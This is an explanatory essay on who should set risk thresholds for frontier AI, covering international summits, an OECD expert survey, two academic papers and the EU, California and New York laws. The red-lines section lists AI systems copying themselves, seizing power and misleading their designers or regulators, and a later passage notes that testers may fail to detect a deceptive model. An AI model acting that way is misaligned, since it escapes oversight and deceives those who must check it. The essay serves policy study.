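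France shifted the Paris summit's focus away from safety towards adoption, investment and inclusion, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that fifty-eight countries signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and the UK did not. China, which had not signed the ministers' statement at Seoul, signed in Paris. The text, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), contains no threshold and no new deadline for proposing one. A reporter for the news site Transformer, which had obtained the statement early, wrote in *Leaked* that it failed to build on any commitment from the previous summits.

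The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 did not produce a common threshold either. The Seoul promise seems to have lapsed without any government withdrawing it. The change of theme in Paris partly explains this, but the OECD's results suggest that the governments would have struggled anyway, because experts who broadly favoured thresholds disagreed on where to set them.

### What the experts agreed on

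*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* covers both the expert survey and the public consultation. The OECD and its partners invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and asked participants to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Participants gave five ways of setting thresholds the following average ratings.

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
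|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

Respondents gave their lowest rating to the idea that companies should keep the decision for good, and their second-lowest to an arrangement close to what supporters of the Seoul commitments had in mind in 2024. Their main worry was conflicts of interest, and the statement about these got the second-highest rating of all, 1.54.

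They wanted thresholds that governments could enforce (1.46) and outsiders could verify (1.56), but they did not want governments to set them alone. These views are compatible because a panel could choose a limit, an accredited tester could check a model against it, and a regulator could punish a company that ignored it.

Respondents agreed less strongly on what a threshold should do. They thought a company should examine a model further if its estimated risk exceeded a threshold (1.49). They were neutral (0.00) on whether exceeding it should automatically bar the model's release, mainly because nobody can estimate the risk reliably. They were somewhat more willing to require a pause when a model crossed a capability threshold and the company lacked adequate safeguards (0.83).

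Respondents from companies also differed from the rest on whether a company should tell an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, giving the idea an average of 0.5, compared with 1.33 among everyone else. On separate thresholds for models with published weights, company respondents averaged −0.42 and everyone else averaged 0.52. The two groups disagree about who should be able to intervene, and more research on measurement would not remove that disagreement.

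The results are limited evidence. Nearly a third of respondents lived in the United States, and respondents were never directly asked whether thresholds were a good idea, so the survey may have nudged them towards thresholds. "Stakeholder panels" is also an easy answer to like, but it leaves open who would choose the members and what would happen if they disagreed, as these respondents did.

In another survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 51% and 78% of experts wanted third parties to set intolerable-risk thresholds, according to Raman and colleagues. That is less support than the sample might suggest, since only 7.9% of respondents came from industry. Almost 97% thought it was technically feasible to halt development or deployment when a threshold was breached.

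### Who knows enough to decide

Supporters of letting companies set thresholds usually argue that companies understand their models, see test results first, know how people use their products, and can change a threshold within weeks when a test turns out to be flawed. Opponents usually cite the conflict of interest that worried the OECD's respondents.

Koessler and colleagues accept that companies know more about capabilities and usage, but point out that governments have information companies lack. Intelligence agencies know something about how many people are trying to build biological weapons, how competent they are and which parts of society are most vulnerable. Estimating risk requires both kinds of knowledge. In the hypothetical derivation of a capability threshold, the developer assumed that there would be 0.2 serious attempts at an attack each year and that the model would raise each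 attempt's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. The developer's tests help estimate the rise in the chance of success, but a government is much better placed to estimate the number of attempts. If there were actually 0.4 attempts a year, the same model would add twice as much risk.

Neither governments nor companies can do the whole calculation alone. Governments know too little to judge a particular model without the company's help, but they could still state the level of risk they will accept, since that is a judgement about values and requires no access to the model.

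Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. For now, they want these thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, because risk estimates are so poor. A company would use the risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. If regulators set the risk threshold, a company could choose its own safeguards and would have a reason to find cheaper or better ones. The regulator would not have to write rules about refusal systems that might be obsolete in a year.

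A regulator could also set one baseline for measuring added risk. Otherwise, companies might include in their baselines the models they expect rivals to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

One serious objection is that the regulator would have to check the companies' arithmetic, which takes staff and expertise that many governments lack. To make low estimates harder to engineer, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the work among separate assessors. One would judge how much a model helps an attacker choose a biological agent, another how much it helps the attacker acquire it, and others would assess the later steps, up to release. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to push the final estimate below the limit. This would probably reduce deliberate manipulation, but it would do less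 to correct an error that all the assessors share, such as an outdated belief about how hard laboratory work is.

Another objection is that a general-purpose model is like electricity, with so many uses that its developer cannot foresee all the consequences or be responsible for them. Koessler and colleagues treat this as a question of scope, since a regulator could apply the limit only to harms that follow fairly directly from the model. The case for applying it is strongest when a single event causes large-scale harm and no other business, such as one that built a product on the model, could be held responsible. A biological attack would often meet these conditions, but job losses from automation would not.

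Governments might also choose badly, or very differently from one another. Koessler and colleagues cite a comparison of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British authorities treated a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable when companies transport dangerous substances. The Swiss figure for fixed installations and tunnels was 1 in a billion, 100,000 times stricter. The difference in activities may justify some of the gap. But both are rich European countries regulating familiar dangers with decades of accident data, so it would be surprising if 27 governments agreed on a number for AI within nine months.

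Some of the variation comes from choices that no amount of data can settle. The Dutch nuclear regulator sets its limit at 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people, and divides the limit by the square of any increase in the number of deaths:

limit for 10 × N deaths = 1 in 100,000 ÷ N²

For 1,000 deaths, N is 100, so the limit is 1 in a billion. The accident is 100 times worse but must be 10,000 times less likely. A regulator that cared only about the average number of deaths would require it to be only 100 times less likely. The Dutch rule reflects an aversion to large disasters. Many people share that aversion, but a company developing AI has no obvious mandate to adopt or reject it for everyone else.

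### Margins of safety and the place of benefits

Raman and colleagues also think industry cannot make the choice alone, partly because tolerance for risk varies between countries. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could repair might be catastrophic in a poorer one, and a model released in California is usually available in both. They want governments to set a limit on how severe a harm can be, and developers to prove that their models stay within it. When evidence is thin, putting the burden of proof on developers favours delay, whereas requiring a regulator to show that a model is dangerous would favour release.

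They would set the threshold where a model "substantially" increases a risk, well before the risk becomes severe. They would leave a wider margin for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, and suggest a threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert. If experts scored 80% on a test of laboratory knowledge, for example, a developer might have to keep the weights private once its model reached 40%.

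The margin widens further if a developer judges its model by the upper end of its range of estimates. Raman and colleagues would treat a range that overlaps the threshold as a reason for more testing. Suppose the limit is a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of novices who complete a laboratory task with the model's help, and a trial finds a rise of 6 points, with a range from 1 to 11. The upper end exceeds the limit even though the average is below it. The range narrows roughly with the square root of the number of participants, so if the average stayed at 6, the developer would need about 56% more people to bring the upper end down to 10, because (5 ÷ 4)² is about 1.56. A company that believes its model is safe therefore has a reason to pay for a better trial.

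Raman and colleagues also oppose setting a threshold so low that any detectable effect counts as intolerable, since developers would then have a reason to run small trials that detect nothing. They call for "good, not perfect" thresholds and accept that some will turn out to be too strict.

The two papers disagree about benefits. Raman and colleagues think no benefit could justify accepting an intolerable risk. Koessler and colleagues think that whoever defines a threshold should always take benefits into account, as regulators did when they compared nuclear power with coal. Once the threshold exists, a company should not be able to justify exceeding it by citing the good its model might do.

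Koessler and colleagues have the stronger argument. A 1 in a million chance of a disaster might be worth accepting for a model that cures common diseases but not for one that writes slightly better advertisements, so a limit set without considering benefits would be too strict for one or too loose for the other. Raman and colleagues' position makes more sense as advice for when a developer is making the decision, because a developer under commercial pressure can always imagine large benefits. They also allow regulators to weigh benefits for risks below the intolerable level, so the two papers may differ little in practice.

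Neither paper proposes a number for the main danger, biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues give a method for choosing one. Raman and colleagues recommend a threshold at which a model is "substantially more useful" than existing sources for malicious use of such weapons, and they define "substantial" as more than detectable. In their other examples, they write "x%" and "y%" in place of figures. This is reasonable for academics who want governments to decide, but it means that the most detailed advice available to governments in early 2025 still left them the hardest task, choosing the numbers.

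### The call for red lines

Some scientists proposed limits that do not depend on safeguards at all. The survey for the OECD uses "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable regardless of any mitigation. In March 2024, two months before Seoul, a group of Western and Chinese scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety had agreed on five red lines. Under them, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
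- take actions to unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of these lines.

More than 200 public figures, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, during the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but left the exact lines for governments to decide. They were therefore asking for the thresholds that ministers had promised at Seoul to work on, along with a ban on crossing them.

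Red lines have some advantages over a probability threshold. Governments can agree to forbid something without agreeing on how likely it is, as they did in the Biological Weapons Convention. A red line also removes the need to judge whether safeguards are "adequate", a judgement on which the company frameworks depend. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra because it judged the safeguards sufficient. But the model can attack well-protected software by itself, which arguably crosses the scientists' fourth line, and under that line no refusal system or vetting of customers would have made it acceptable.

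A strict red line would also deny such a model to the companies and governments that want it to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. If one country ignored the agreement, the others would face its attacks without the best tools for defence. The case for a red line is stronger for biological weapons because, as Raman and colleagues note, physical defences against an attack take longer and cost more than software patches.

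Red lines also pose measurement problems. "Substantially increase" is as open to interpretation in an international agreement as in a company's policy, and testers may be unable to detect a model that deceives them. Respondents to the OECD's survey still supported pausing development more strongly at a red line (1.27) than at a capability threshold when safeguards were inadequate (0.83). They may have found it easier to agree to stop over something they had already called unacceptable. Governments had announced no international agreement on red lines by October 2026.

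### What the laws require

The EU set a numerical threshold in law before any company had to write a framework under that law. Under the AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk to society, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act sets no comparable number for how much risk is acceptable. In July 2025, the EU published a Code of Practice to show developers how to meet their duties.

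Under the Code, each company that signs defines its own tiers of systemic risk, mainly by what a model can do, and explains which level it would accept. It must leave a safety margin and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Raman and colleagues quoted similar language from a draft, which asked companies to state when development would "not proceed" because mitigations were insufficient. A company may revise its framework but must record its reasons and give the new version to the EU's AI Office. The Code is voluntary, but the Act is binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.

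California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines the catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it sets no probability or capability limit. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it fails to follow the framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

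New York came closer to setting a limit of its own. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The G7 had used "unreasonable" in the Hiroshima code without saying who would interpret it. Under the New York bill, a court could have interpreted it, so a company's own threshold would not have been final. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

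| | Who sets the limit on a model's risk | Whether the company may change it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The company, subject to review by the AI Office | Yes, with recorded reasons that go to the AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, and possible restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| California's SB 53 | The company | Yes, with published reasons | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
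| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The company | Yes, with published reasons | Penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |

The US government took a lighter approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord under which the companies would "self-police" their development of AI, as the Associated Press reported. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. The auditor can check whether a company followed its policy, a job that the White House commitments of 2023 assigned to nobody, but a company could pass that check with a policy that isn't strict enough.

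The earlier company that chose a limit of 3 in 10,000 could release the hypothetical model with no safeguards. California's law probably allows that limit, as long as the company describes how it assesses the risk and does not make misleading statements about it. If the company then released a model with a residual risk of 4 in 10,000, the state could penalise it for breaking its own framework. If it first raised its limit to 5 in 10,000 and published a reason, it could lawfully release the same model.

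This is still a real change from the Seoul pledges, under which a company that ignored its framework risked only criticism. But it may also encourage vague thresholds, which are harder to breach than precise ones. A company that expects an attorney general to read its framework has a reason to write "meaningful help" and leave out the number. California's penalty is small enough that a large developer could treat it as a business expense, though few would want to defend the case in public.

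The EU has gone further, because the Commission can act against a model even when the developer considers its risk acceptable. If the Commission used that power repeatedly, its decisions would gradually establish how much risk is too much, and companies would have to adjust their thresholds to match. But in late 2026 it had been able to fine these developers for only months, and it had not published its own maximum level of risk. A developer could therefore still choose its threshold and wait to see whether the Commission objected.

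The laws have thus mostly made companies answerable for thresholds that they still choose. Legislators had practical reasons not to set the thresholds themselves, since a limit in a statute is slow to correct and nobody could tell them with confidence what the right number was. But the experts whom the OECD surveyed had rejected letting companies set thresholds alone, even as an interim measure until governments were ready. The laws in California and New York come close to that interim arrangement, but they set no date for governments to take over.
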